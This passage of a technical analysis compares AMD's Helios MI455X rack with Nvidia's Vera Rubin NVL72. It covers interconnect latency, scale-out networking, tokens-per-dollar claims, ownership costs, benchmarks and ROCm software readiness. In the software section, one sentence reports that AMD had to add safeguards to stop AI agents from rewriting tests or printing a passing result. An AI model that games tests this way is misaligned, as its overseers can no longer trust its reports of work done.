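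AMD could wait for those switches or use one that already existed. Shan and colleagues report that the only chip on sale with enough bandwidth was Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet switch, so UALoE carries the memory operations inside Ethernet packets. Helios uses only 432 of the chip's 512 lanes, six for each GPU, which leaves about a sixth of the switch's capacity unused. Nvidia, by contrast, sized its own switch for exactly 72 GPUs.

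Dedicated UALink switches should arrive in products in 2027. Astera Labs and Upscale AI were aiming to have their first ones ready in late 2026. Bowman expects accelerators, switches and chip designs to be widely available around 2027. Astera's chief executive, Jitendra Mohan, also expects the first customer systems to ramp up in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. Customers who receive Helios before then should plan to run it on Ethernet.

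Swapping the switches later may not be simple either. Shan and colleagues list UALink on the MI455X at 128 gigabits per second per lane, the speed it uses for network cards, and UALoE at about 200 gigabits per second per lane. Before counting on an upgrade, a buyer should ask AMD whether the GPU can use UALink switches at full speed.

### The case against Ethernet, and AMD's answer

In *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (June 2026), Shilov warned that "the downsides of Ethernet could hamstring performance". As he had explained in an earlier Tom's Hardware article on UALink, engineers developed Ethernet to send packets between separate machines. When Ethernet is used to read and write memory, a network card normally has to translate each operation into a network command, which takes time. Shilov put the round trip at about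 2 microseconds or more, compared with UALink's target of less than 1. Bowman adds that an Ethernet switch needs three to four times as much silicon as a UALink switch, and so uses more power.

AMD made its case for Ethernet at the July launch without addressing the article directly. Its *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) emphasises that Ethernet is mature, that each message crosses only one switch, and that the network can route around failures without stopping the work.

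AMD's architecture paper contains a better answer to Shilov's objection. AMD's engineers built the UALoE interface into the GPU package instead of putting a general-purpose network card between the GPU and the switch. The interface handles only memory operations between GPUs over short links, so it can be much simpler than a network card. Shilov's figure of 2 microseconds therefore probably overstates the delay in Helios.

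AMD calls the network "low-latency" but gives no figure. Finn quotes 250 nanoseconds for one Ethernet switch, but that switch is Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra, which has half the bandwidth of the Tomahawk 6 in Helios. At the launch, neither rack had public benchmarks from third parties, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*. Shilov's warning is plausible, but only a measurement on a Helios rack can confirm or refute it.

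### How long an exchange of expert traffic takes

A calculation can at least show when the delay would matter. Assume that each token goes to eight experts, all on other GPUs. The sender transmits 7,168 one-byte numbers to each expert, and each expert returns 7,168 two-byte numbers. This comes to 172 KB per token per layer. If the load is even, every GPU sends and receives the same amount, so

time per layer = latency + (tokens per GPU × 172 KB) ÷ 1.8 TB/s

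The table uses a round-trip latency of 1 microsecond for a network built for memory operations and 2 microseconds for ordinary Ethernet. These are Shilov's general figures, not measurements of NVLink 6 or UALoE.

| Tokens per GPU | Data sent per GPU | Bandwidth alone | With 1 µs latency | With 2 µs latency | Extra time at 2 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 MB | 0.1 µs | 1.1 µs | 2.1 µs | 91% |
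| 16 | 2.8 MB | 1.5 µs | 2.5 µs | 3.5 µs | 40% |
| 128 | 22 MB | 12.2 µs | 13.2 µs | 14.2 µs | 8% |
| 4,096 | 705 MB | 391 µs | 392 µs | 393 µs | 0.3% |

Counting only bandwidth, the two racks take the same time. Latency accounts for more than half of the total time below about 10 tokens per GPU on the network with lower latency, and below about 21 on the other. An operator serving a few users very quickly would be in that range, while prefill and training would be above it because they process thousands of tokens at once.

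Even for decode, the effect on users is often small. One extra microsecond in each of 60 layers adds 60 microseconds per token. For a user receiving 100 tokens per second, each token takes 10 milliseconds, so the slowdown is 0.6%. At 1,000 tokens per second, it would be 6%. Tensor parallelism would increase the slowdown, since every all-reduce also has to wait for the network.

At moderate loads, a small difference in bandwidth matters as much as the latency. For example, if Nvidia's October revision had cut NVLink's speed by 10%, the exchange at 128 tokens per GPU would take 1.4 microseconds longer, which would more than cancel the assumed 1-microsecond advantage. Uneven traffic can matter more than either. If one GPU receives twice the average traffic, the transfer takes about twice as long on both racks, and software that spreads popular experts more evenly would help more than a faster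 switch.

### Vulcano and the network between racks

GPUs in different racks exchange messages through network cards instead of sharing memory. The Vulcano 800 card has one 800-gigabit port, which carries 100 GB/s in each direction. With three cards, an MI455X can send 300 GB/s to other racks, a sixth of what it can send within its own. Not counting latency, the 128-token exchange from the table would take 73 microseconds at that speed, compared with 12 within the rack.

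Ordinary Ethernet is poorly suited to AI training because it normally sends all the packets of one data stream along the same path. In an office network with thousands of small streams, the load evens out across the paths. An AI cluster has a few very large streams, and when two of them share a path, they slow each other down while other paths go unused.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, has published a standard to fix this, and AMD (2026) says Vulcano fully complies with version 1.0. According to Shan and colleagues, the card spreads the packets of each stream over all available paths and shifts traffic away from paths that are filling up. Packets can then arrive out of order, so the receiving card writes each one directly to its place in GPU memory and requests only the missing ones again. Nvidia gets a similar result by pairing its ConnectX cards with its Spectrum-X Ethernet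 switches.

Both designs can connect very large clusters. Shan and colleagues describe a cluster of 131,000 MI455X GPUs, which would need 6,144 switches in two layers. The cloud company Lambda says Nvidia's Ethernet can connect 128,000 GPUs and its InfiniBand 41,000.

### What 50% more scale-out bandwidth is worth

AMD claims that Helios has 50% more scale-out bandwidth than Vera Rubin. This is correct for a rack with three Vulcano cards per GPU, which provide 2.4 terabits per second per GPU, compared with Nvidia's 1.6. With two cards per GPU, the racks have equal scale-out bandwidth. Shan and colleagues expect most customers to choose two, so the typical Helios rack would have no advantage here.

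For customers who do buy the third card, AMD estimates that AI jobs finish up to 13% sooner. This figure comes from a simulation of 8,000 MI455X GPUs training a mixture-of-experts model, with three cards per GPU instead of two, according to the footnote in *AI Networking Built for Scale*. AMD did not simulate an Nvidia system. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) points out that AMD's results assume ideal behaviour.

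The simulated job seems to have depended heavily on the scale-out network. Giving each GPU a third network card raises bandwidth by 50%, which cuts the time spent on communication by a third. For that to shorten the whole job by 13%, the GPUs must have spent about 39% of their time waiting for the network when they had two cards each. The wait was longer because AMD's simulation did not overlap some of the communication with computing. A job that spends 10% of its time waiting would finish only about 3% sooner with the third card.

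The gain would be smaller still if only gradients crossed between racks. Suppose each rack holds a full copy of a trillion-parameter model and produces two bytes of gradient per parameter. In an all-reduce across many racks, every GPU would have to send about 56 GB, which takes 0.28 seconds with two network cards and 0.19 with three. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the third card saves about 1%, or nothing if the GPUs can compute while they send. The third card would help more if the model were too large for one rack and its expert traffic had to cross between racks.

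AMD also says that its design can cut network switching costs by up to 33% in a cluster of 32,000 GPUs. The totals in its footnote, $124 million for a competing network and $93 million for its own, give a saving of 25%. Dividing the difference by the lower total instead of the higher one gives 33%. The prices and quantities in the same footnote multiply out to different totals, $270 million and $197 million, which is a saving of 27%. A buyer would do better to get quotes for both networks than to rely on AMD's percentage.

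### Open standards or one vendor's design

Futurum Group argues that open standards let Helios owners replace switches and network cards, and eventually the accelerators, while keeping the rack design. Fierce Network adds that cloud companies can manage the network with Ethernet tools and skills they already have.

The argument is strongest for the scale-out network, where several companies sell compatible equipment. The market has also moved toward Ethernet, which made up about two-thirds of switch sales for AI clusters in early 2026, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro cited by Fierce Network. In 2023, InfiniBand held roughly 80% of the market. But Nvidia also supports Ethernet between racks, so customers don't have to buy Helios to use it.

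Inside the rack, customers still have little real choice of supplier. Converge Digest's *AMD and HPE Team on Open Rack-Scale Helios Architecture* reports that the server maker HPE developed its own scale-up switch for Helios with Broadcom. Until UALink switches arrive, customers who want the full bandwidth depend on Broadcom for the switch chip. Nvidia has begun to license NVLink to other chip designers, including Amazon for a future accelerator, but it still controls the technology.

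Nvidia's approach has practical advantages for now. It designed the GPU, the switch and the cabling together, and its signals cross the back of the rack without amplification. Shan and colleagues report that up to 85% of the links in Helios need retimers, chips that read a weakened signal and send out a fresh copy. A rack needs more than 550 retimers, which raises cost and power use and slows assembly. Helios also has loose "flyover" cables inside its trays. Nvidia removed such cables from Vera Rubin's compute trays after they caused manufacturing trouble in its earlier racks. AMD replies that flyover cables lose less signal than circuit boards and that retimers allow for variation between parts and for ageing. Both points are reasonable, but Helios still has more parts that can fail.

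For a rack arriving in 2026 or early 2027, Nvidia's tested design is worth more than AMD's openness. Nvidia has worked through the problems of two generations of 72-GPU racks, and AMD's customers can't yet buy a competing switch of the same speed. That could change once UALink switches are on sale. A buyer who wants that choice could ask AMD to specify in the contract which future switches the rack will accept.

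## Checking AMD's claim of up to 30% more tokens per dollar

AMD claims that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the Vera Rubin NVL72, based on its own estimates of how fast each rack produces tokens and how much each costs per hour. The claim is plausible, but public figures can't confirm a speed or price advantage large enough to support it.

### What AMD compared

For the comparison, AMD chose Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. According to the footnotes in its launch post, AMD modelled the output of a Helios rack in July 2026 and compared it with Nvidia's published modelled figures for Vera Rubin. It compared them at low, medium and high interactivity, which is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. AMD then combined the three results and set them against its own projection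 of hourly GPU prices "based on market conditions".

NAND Research points out that Nvidia has not corroborated the result. The footnotes omit the prices and throughput (total tokens per second) behind the 30%, so nobody outside AMD can repeat the calculation.

Companies often have to rely on models before a launch, and AMD had working chips to check its own model against. The harder problem is that AMD and Nvidia each built one of the two models. If Nvidia's engineers were more cautious about software delays than AMD's, some of AMD's lead would come from that difference.

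The October cut in Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth, from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s, favours AMD. Nvidia's projections presumably assumed the earlier figure. For work limited entirely by memory bandwidth, the cut would increase a 10% throughput lead for Helios to about 26%.

### How much has to come from price

The claim is a ratio of two ratios:

tokens-per-dollar ratio = throughput ratio ÷ price ratio

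If the two racks had equal throughput, Helios would have to be about 23% cheaper per hour to deliver 30% more tokens per dollar (1 ÷ 1.30 = 0.77). AMD's model gives Helios a lead in throughput, which Futurum Group describes as a double-digit percentage per GPU at all three levels of interactivity. With 10% more throughput, Helios would have to be about 15% cheaper (1.10 ÷ 1.30 = 0.85). With 20% more, it would have to be about 8% cheaper, and only with 30% more could it cost the same as Vera Rubin.

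So unless the modelled throughput lead was close to 30%, AMD was counting on a lower price. But a lower hourly rental price may not be a pure saving for customers. If cloud companies have to rent out AMD's GPUs for 15% less, one likely reason is that customers expect to spend more effort getting their software to run on them, and those who take the discount also have to put in that effort.

### Total output against speed per user

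An operator chooses how many users a rack serves at once. Serving more users raises the rack's total output but slows each answer. Plotting total output against interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens, gives a downward curve. Each point on the curve is a different way of running the same rack.

A rack's total output can fall steeply as the speed for each user rises. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, analysed an early test of Vera Rubin running the model DeepSeek-R1. The rack produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt when each user received 300 tokens per second, and 70,703 when each received 350. Output per megawatt therefore fell 27% for a 17% gain in speed. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a million output tokens cost $4.18 at the faster setting, which implies about $3.06 at the slower one.

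The gap between two machines usually depends on how fast the operator serves each user. In the same analysis, Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 NVL72 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user. The lead grew to about four times near 200 and 5.4 times at 300, and at 350 the GB300 could not serve the model.

AMD's own results vary even more. In its press release, AMD advertises 34 times the throughput of its previous GPU, the MI355X, on DeepSeek V4 Flash. XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* gives the full range as 4 to 34 times, with the largest gains at the highest speeds per user.

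Combining three points into one number hides these differences. Averaging Vera Rubin's leads of 2, 4 and 5.4 over the GB300 gives 3.8, but an operator whose users are content with 100 tokens per second would see only about half that. AMD doesn't explain how it combined its three results for Helios. Adding up the tokens would give the low-interactivity result the most weight, because total output is highest there, while averaging the three percentages would weight them equally. A buyer should ask AMD for each result separately, along with its tokens per second per user.

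### How the model and the prompts can change the winner

*InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark with a public dashboard, shows that rankings can change with the workload, which a test of only one workload can hide. Its AMD results are for the MI355X, which has no rack-scale network, so they can't predict how Helios will perform.

On the model GLM 5.3, the MI355X beat the GB300 NVL72 in performance per dollar over part of the curve when it ran ATOM, AMD's own serving software. With SGLang, an open-source alternative, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token on the same model at 150 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis says that even free AMD chips would not have closed that gap. The operator would still have to pay for power and the building. On Qwen3.5, again with SGLang, Nvidia was up to 20 times cheaper. On MiniMax M3, Nvidia's eight-GPU servers beat its racks because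 the software that assigns requests to GPUs had become the bottleneck.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. In one comparison of performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 until August, when work on the serving software vLLM changed the result. AMD's engineers had earlier raised the MI355X's output on the same model from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU in 26 days.

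The length of the prompts also matters. AMD's figures of 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out resemble one long reasoning task, whereas coding agents can have much longer prompts and much shorter replies. SemiAnalysis recorded about three months of its own staff's coding sessions to build a test called AgentX, and Shan and colleagues give the median request as 140,000 tokens in and 396 out. With unlimited storage for the cache, a rack could reuse 99.2% of the typical prompt from earlier turns and process only about 1,100 new tokens, but it would still have to hold and reread the whole conversation.

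It is unclear which rack AMD's choice of workload favours. A larger model such as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would probably help Helios, which has more HBM, while agent sessions with many pauses could help Vera Rubin, which has more CPU memory for idle caches.

### What a Helios rack costs per million tokens

A company that buys racks has to work out its own hourly cost because it doesn't pay an hourly market price. The only public price for Helios is a press estimate. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse With MI455X* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, and NAND Research repeats the range as "reported list pricing". Large customers negotiate, and AMD gives some of them share warrants that work as a further discount.

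The calculation below starts from the middle of that range, $5.25 million. It adds $576,000 for the network connecting the rack to others, based on the $8,000 per GPU that Shan and colleagues expect for a large cluster. If the rack price already includes the network cards, this counts them twice. The remaining inputs are illustrative. The buyer borrows the whole sum at 10% interest and uses the rack for five years. The rack and its cooling draw 250 kW at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the building, staff and repairs cost $400,000 a year.

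yearly repayment = amount borrowed × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. The repayment comes to $1.54 million a year and the electricity to $0.18 million. Adding the other costs brings the rack's total to $2.11 million a year, which is $241 an hour or $3.35 per GPU-hour.

cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens sold per hour

If each GPU can generate 3,000 tokens per second at the speed users want, and the operator sells 60% of what the rack could produce (the utilisation), the rack sells 467 million tokens an hour.

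| Case | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Base case | $0.52 |
| Rack price of $5.0 million | $0.50 |
| Rack price of $5.5 million | $0.53 |
| Four years of use instead of five | $0.59 |
| 6% interest instead of 10% | $0.48 |
| Electricity at 16 cents instead of 8 | $0.56 |
| Utilisation of 40% instead of 60% | $0.78 |
| Utilisation of 80% instead of 60% | $0.39 |

The result varies by only about 6% across the whole range of prices reported in the press. Utilisation matters far more. A 30% advantage in tokens per dollar would disappear if Helios's utilisation were 23% lower than Vera Rubin's, for example because of repairs or unfinished software. That is a serious possibility in the early months of a first-generation rack.

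### Whether Helios is cheaper than Vera Rubin

The closest counterpart to the Helios estimate for Vera Rubin is its cost of ownership, which Ibarra and colleagues put at $3.57 per GPU-hour, including the hardware, electricity and data centre, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. These are costs to an operator that owns the equipment, so they are lower than rental prices.

The purchase price implied by the figure depends on how long the rack is in use. The table uses the same assumptions about interest, power, networking and other costs as the Helios calculation. The last column shows how much more throughput a $5.25 million Helios rack would need to deliver 30% more tokens per dollar.

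| Years of use | Vera Rubin rack price implied by $3.57 | Helios cost per GPU-hour | Throughput lead Helios needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4.7 million | $3.83 | 39% |
| 5 | $5.8 million | $3.35 | 22% |
| 6 | $6.7 million | $3.03 | 10% |

For AMD's claim to hold, Helios would need a lead of only 10% if the racks are used for six years. If they are used for four, it would need a larger lead than AMD has claimed for any specification except HBM capacity and scale-out bandwidth. The uncertainty about Vera Rubin's price is larger than the difference AMD is trying to show, so these figures can't establish which rack is cheaper, let alone whether one is 15% cheaper.

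A discount on the rack lowers the cost per token by a smaller percentage, because a cheaper rack still needs the same building and electricity. In the five-year case, cutting the hourly cost by 15% would require a rack price of roughly $4.5 million, which is about 23% below Nvidia's and well under the range reported in the press. Buyers would therefore need to work out the full hourly cost before comparing quotes.

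AMD may soon have a cheaper option. In November it announced the MI450X, a GPU for Helios racks with less memory than the MI455X. According to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026), the MI450X keeps the rack's throughput. If AMD prices it well below the MI455X, the MI450X could offer more tokens per dollar to operators whose models and conversations fit in the smaller memory.

### Measured results for Helios

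No outside tester appears to have published a comparison of Helios and Vera Rubin by early December 2026. Ibarra and colleagues report that AMD has committed to submitting Helios to InferenceX, but as of September the benchmark's list of chips did not include the MI455X.

AMD presented inference test results for the MI455X in a Helios rack in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026). *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports one result, 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in the "Offline" scenario of MLPerf, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AMD says this is up to 30% above Vera Rubin's published result, which would make Nvidia's figure about 16,400.

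This is better evidence than the July model because it comes from a working MI455X. A real 30% lead in throughput would be enough to support AMD's claim without any discount. But the Offline scenario supplies all the requests at once and sets no limit on response time, so it measures the low-interactivity end of the curve, which represents overnight batch jobs better than a chatbot with people waiting.

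The two results probably also come from different dates. Vera Rubin first appeared in the MLPerf Inference round of 16 September. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* lists instructions for reproducing AMD's entries in that round, which cover the MI355X, MI350X and MI350P, so the MI455X figure seems to come from a separate, later run. Two months of tuning can matter at this stage. Nvidia reports that software alone raised performance on its systems by up to 1.6 times between the April and September rounds.

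Ibarra and colleagues also criticize AMD for still showing Helios results on gpt-oss-120b in summer 2026. That model has 120 billion parameters, which is small enough to fit on a single MI455X, so it hardly needs a rack.

### Nvidia's figures for Vera Rubin

Nvidia has more measurements, but nearly all of them compare Vera Rubin with Nvidia's own older racks, so they are little help in judging Helios. In the most reliable one, the September MLPerf result, Vera Rubin delivered up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 NVL72, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Since each Rubin GPU costs about 51% more per hour to own, that works out to up to about 2.4 times as many tokens per dollar.

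The tenfold gain per megawatt that CoreWeave reported in July shrinks more when examined. CoreWeave used prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, at about 150 tokens per second per user, on a pre-production rack with no network to other racks. Ibarra and colleagues point out that CoreWeave compared the new hardware with a GB200 running software from 2025. Against the GB200's July 2026 performance, they found Vera Rubin about 1.5 times cheaper per token at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times cheaper at 200. A buyer choosing between new racks for a workload like CoreWeave's should expect a cost advantage between those two figures.

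Nvidia's largest claims come from its own run of AgentX. At 160 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* adds a claim of up to 35 times lower cost per token and notes that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. A SemiAnalysis headline gives a larger figure of 67 times better performance per dollar.

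Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the GB300's, so ratios like these can't describe the two racks under conditions that suit both. They most likely come from a part of the curve where the GB300 can barely run the workload. Ibarra and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect in the earlier test, where the lead reached 5.4 times only because the GB300 was at its top speed. An operator who needs that speed from that model would save a great deal, but most others would save much less.

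Nvidia's 35-fold cost claim also needs explaining. In the analysis by Ibarra and colleagues, a lead of 5.4 times per megawatt shrank to 5 times per dollar. With the same costs, a lead of 30 times per megawatt would shrink to about 28 times per dollar, so Nvidia must have used different costs or a different point on the curve to reach 35.

Nvidia has chosen its headline numbers as selectively as AMD has, but outsiders can already check some of Nvidia's against MLPerf results and working racks.

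### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would run the same recorded requests on both racks, including the pauses between turns. AgentX does this with a fixed replay recipe, as SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains. The tester would compare the racks at the same tokens per second per user and with the same limit on the wait for the first token. Without that limit, an operator could raise output by keeping new users in a queue.

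Both systems would also have to give equally accurate answers. Requiring them to use the same number format would be too strict, because each chip has its own strengths. Rubin, for example, can store parameters at just over 3 bits each, which the MI455X can't do. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the parameters then need about a quarter less memory than in 4-bit form. If accuracy holds up, Nvidia should get credit for that saving.

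The tester also has to count every GPU. Many operators use separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and leaving out the prefill GPUs makes a system look cheaper than it is. CoreWeave counted the power of both groups, while InferenceX normally counted only the decode GPUs, so Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate the data before comparing the two. Both racks should run the best software available on the same date, and the tester should publish the settings.

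The costs can be compared using two purchase quotes or two rental quotes, provided both cover the same period and include networking and support. Comparing a list price for one rack with a negotiated price for the other could easily produce a 15% difference.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, which plots throughput against interactivity and publishes results continuously, could provide much of the speed data once both companies submit results. A buyer with a large order doesn't have to wait for that. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) recommends testing the customer's own model, context length and response-time target on both platforms, and says AMD is ready to run that benchmark. Buyers should accept the offer and ask for the whole curve of throughput against interactivity before agreeing on a price.

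## Judging whether the software is ready for frontier training and inference

Running a customer's own model on Helios, as AMD has offered to do, would test AMD's ROCm software as much as the hardware. By December 2026, ROCm was probably ready to serve popular models on Helios for a customer with capable engineers. No comparable evidence showed that it was ready to train a frontier model, because the public training results came from older AMD GPUs and mostly from much smaller models.

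### From a model to the GPU

A programmer describes a model in a framework, usually PyTorch, which breaks the model into operations such as multiplying two grids of numbers. The GPU carries out each operation by running a kernel, a small program for that kind of chip. Engineers write the most used kernels by hand, and a compiler generates others. When several GPUs share the work, a communication library moves data between them. A scheduler decides which GPUs handle which job or request, and may restart jobs after a failure.

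| Layer | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for training | PyTorch, Primus | PyTorch, Megatron-LM |
| Framework for serving | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM |
| Compiler | HIP, Triton | CUDA C++, Triton |
| Hand-tuned kernels | AITER, hipBLASLt, Composable Kernel | cuBLAS, cuDNN, CUTLASS |
| Communication library | RCCL, MoRI | NCCL, NIXL |
| Scheduler for requests | ATOMesh | Dynamo |
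| Scheduler for training jobs | Primus-SaFE | Mission Control |

AMD and Nvidia share much of the top software layer. PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang run on both companies' GPUs, and Primus can use Nvidia's open-source Megatron-LM to train models on AMD GPUs.

Both companies' GPUs can also run the same code written in Triton, a language and compiler that OpenAI created for writing kernels. This makes it easier for OpenAI to switch between them, but kernels written for a specific chip can be faster. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's engineers sped up the training of an image model by 28% when they replaced one set of Triton kernels with versions written for AMD's chips.

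### Where CUDA is still ahead

Nvidia can reuse more of its existing software than AMD can. Rubin's instructions are very similar to Blackwell's, while Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X's as completely different from the MI355X's. For example, the MI355X runs threads in groups of 64 and the MI455X in groups of 32. AMD therefore has to rewrite or retune many of its best kernels and keep testing both versions.

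At the launch, AMD (2026) said that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled on MI455X". Shan and colleagues checked the public code that week and found much more limited support. PyTorch's support needed a version of ROCm that AMD had not yet released, and it left out several of the fastest kernels. AMD was publishing a daily SGLang build for the MI455X without testing it on the chip. No public package could spread a model's experts across many GPUs on Helios, although doing so is the main reason to connect 72 of them.

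AMD has made progress since July. Its November result on DeepSeek-R1 shows that the MI455X can serve a large mixture-of-experts model quickly, at least when response time doesn't matter. A buyer should check whether AMD's public software releases now deliver the same speed, since its engineers may have used a special build.

Nvidia also tests its software more thoroughly. In open-source projects, the most useful automatic tests block a proposed change until it passes. AMD wanted its blocking tests for vLLM to reach at least 90% of Nvidia's coverage by the July launch. Shan and colleagues report that AMD missed that target after managers moved GPU clusters away from the team. They put AMD's stable capacity for internal development at less than a tenth of Nvidia's. Weaker testing makes a customer's routine updates more likely to break something that used to work.

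Even so, Shan and colleagues, who once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia, now give it a "great chance" if it fixes this shortage of GPUs and solves its manufacturing problems with Helios. NAND Research is more cautious and calls ROCm's parity with CUDA unproven outside AMD's own demonstrations.

### Serving a model

Serving models is easier than training them. An operator needs fast kernels for only the models it offers, and each copy of a model usually runs on one rack or less. A crash interrupts only the requests in progress on that copy.

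AMD's weakness here is in combining optimisations that work well separately. Operators of large models commonly combine three of them: running prefill and decode on separate GPUs, spreading the experts across many GPUs, and using a 4-bit format. Shan and colleagues found that some of these combinations worked on the MI355X, while others crashed or needed special settings.

Some faults are harder to notice than a crash because they only make the answers less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 running on AMD's software scored about 94% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about 80% when exactly 64 requests ran at once. An operator who tested only at other loads would have missed the drop. An earlier version of the fault made the model write fluent but wrong answers and score zero. Engineers traced that version to a kernel that added up results in memory still holding old values, and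 they fixed it in June. As of July, AMD had declined to prioritise a fix for the remaining drop.

Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, said on stage with Lisa Su at the launch that Claude, Anthropic's model, had set up AMD's AI servers on its own over a weekend, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). The task was to get Anthropic's own software for serving Claude running on AMD hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. "Anyone, human or AI, can now build real models on your platform," Brown said.

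If that is right, switching from Nvidia now takes much less labour. But Brown's remark was about building models, whereas the task concerned inference. Neither account includes the GPU's name or the speed and accuracy of the result. AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so Brown was not a neutral source.

AMD says the two companies' engineers will continue this work, using Claude to tune workloads for AMD's GPUs and speed up ROCm's development. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, which helps because an AI agent can read and change them. One of AMD's agents made a serving workload on the MI355X about 22% faster. But AMD had to add safeguards to stop agents from rewriting the tests or printing a passing result, so a customer should measure such gains independently.

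Agents could therefore reduce Nvidia's software advantage faster than AMD could by hiring. But they also need GPUs to test their code, which worsens AMD's internal shortage.

### Why training is harder

When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all work on the same step and have to wait for the slowest. A numerical error in a kernel spoils some answers during serving, but during training it can corrupt the parameters and affect every later step, and engineers may not notice for days.

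AMD has already run into numerical limits with FP4. Arunachalam and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B entirely in MXFP4 on the MI355X. But when they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, the model did not reach the benchmark's accuracy target with MXFP4 alone, so they switched to FP8 partway through.

Most of the instability came from rounding the gradients. The engineers reduced it with a Hadamard rotation, which spreads an unusually large value across its block of 16 numbers before rounding. A fixed rotation stabilised training, but randomised ones did not. The MI455X's finer scaling factors may help. Until AMD demonstrates that they do on a large model, a buyer should plan training on Helios around its FP8 speed instead of its FP4 peak.

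The other difficulty is hardware failure. In the usual arrangement, one failed GPU stops the whole job, and the job has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the training state. If failures are independent, the time between them shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs:

time between failures = average running time per failure for one GPU ÷ number of GPUs

Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

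time between saves = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

AMD hasn't published a failure rate for the MI455X, so the table uses an assumed rate of one job-stopping failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The other assumptions are that saving a checkpoint pauses training for one minute and restarting takes ten minutes.

| GPUs | Helios racks | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Time lost |
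|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 29 days | 4.8 hours | 0.7% |
| 1,024 | about 14 | 49 hours | 77 minutes | 3% |
| 10,240 | about 142 | 4.9 hours | 24 minutes | 11% |
| 100,000 | about 1,389 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 45% |

The time lost includes saving progress, restarting and repeating work. A first-generation rack could easily fail more often than assumed. If failures were twice as frequent, the job with 10,240 GPUs would lose 17% of its time instead of 11%.

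Good recovery software can help more than reliable hardware. At 100,000 GPUs, halving the failure rate would reduce the loss from 45% to 30%, while cutting each save to ten seconds and each restart to two minutes would reduce it to 16%.

Saving checkpoints quickly also requires fast storage. A checkpoint that includes the optimiser's state typically takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Writing that in one minute requires 233 GB/s, and in ten seconds, 1.4 TB/s. Many systems avoid needing this much bandwidth by copying the checkpoint to CPU memory first, then writing it to storage while training continues.

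AMD's tool for recovering from faults is Primus-SaFE, which monitors a cluster and manages its training jobs. Arunachalam and colleagues describe it as "resilient" but give no recovery times. A buyer planning a large training cluster should ask AMD for these times and for the failure rate it has measured on its own Helios racks.

### What has been trained on AMD GPUs

The best evidence of sustained training is for the MI300X, which is two generations older than the MI455X. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes what it calls production-scale pretraining on MI300X GPUs, with AMD's Pollara network cards and a modified copy of Megatron-LM. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers a later model pretrained and fine-tuned on the same hardware.

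ZAYA1-8B is a mixture-of-experts model, but it has only 8 billion parameters in total. A trillion-parameter model is 125 times as large and has to be split across many more GPUs, which puts far more strain on the communication library. The ZAYA1-8B report leaves "substantially larger models" to future work.

MLCommons' MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. In the June 2026 round, eight MI355X GPUs came within about 5% of eight Nvidia B200s on Llama 3.1 8B and on fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, according to Arunachalam and colleagues. AMD was already competitive on small systems a year earlier, when its MI325X matched Nvidia's H200, Genkina reported in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*.

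AMD's first multi-server entries came in that June round. AMD trained the image model FLUX.1 on 64 MI325X GPUs, and Oracle (2026) trained it on 512 MI300X GPUs in 74.44 minutes. All of Oracle's submitted runs reached the accuracy target. Oracle's entry was the largest yet on AMD GPUs and shows that ROCm can run synchronized training on 512 of them for more than an hour.

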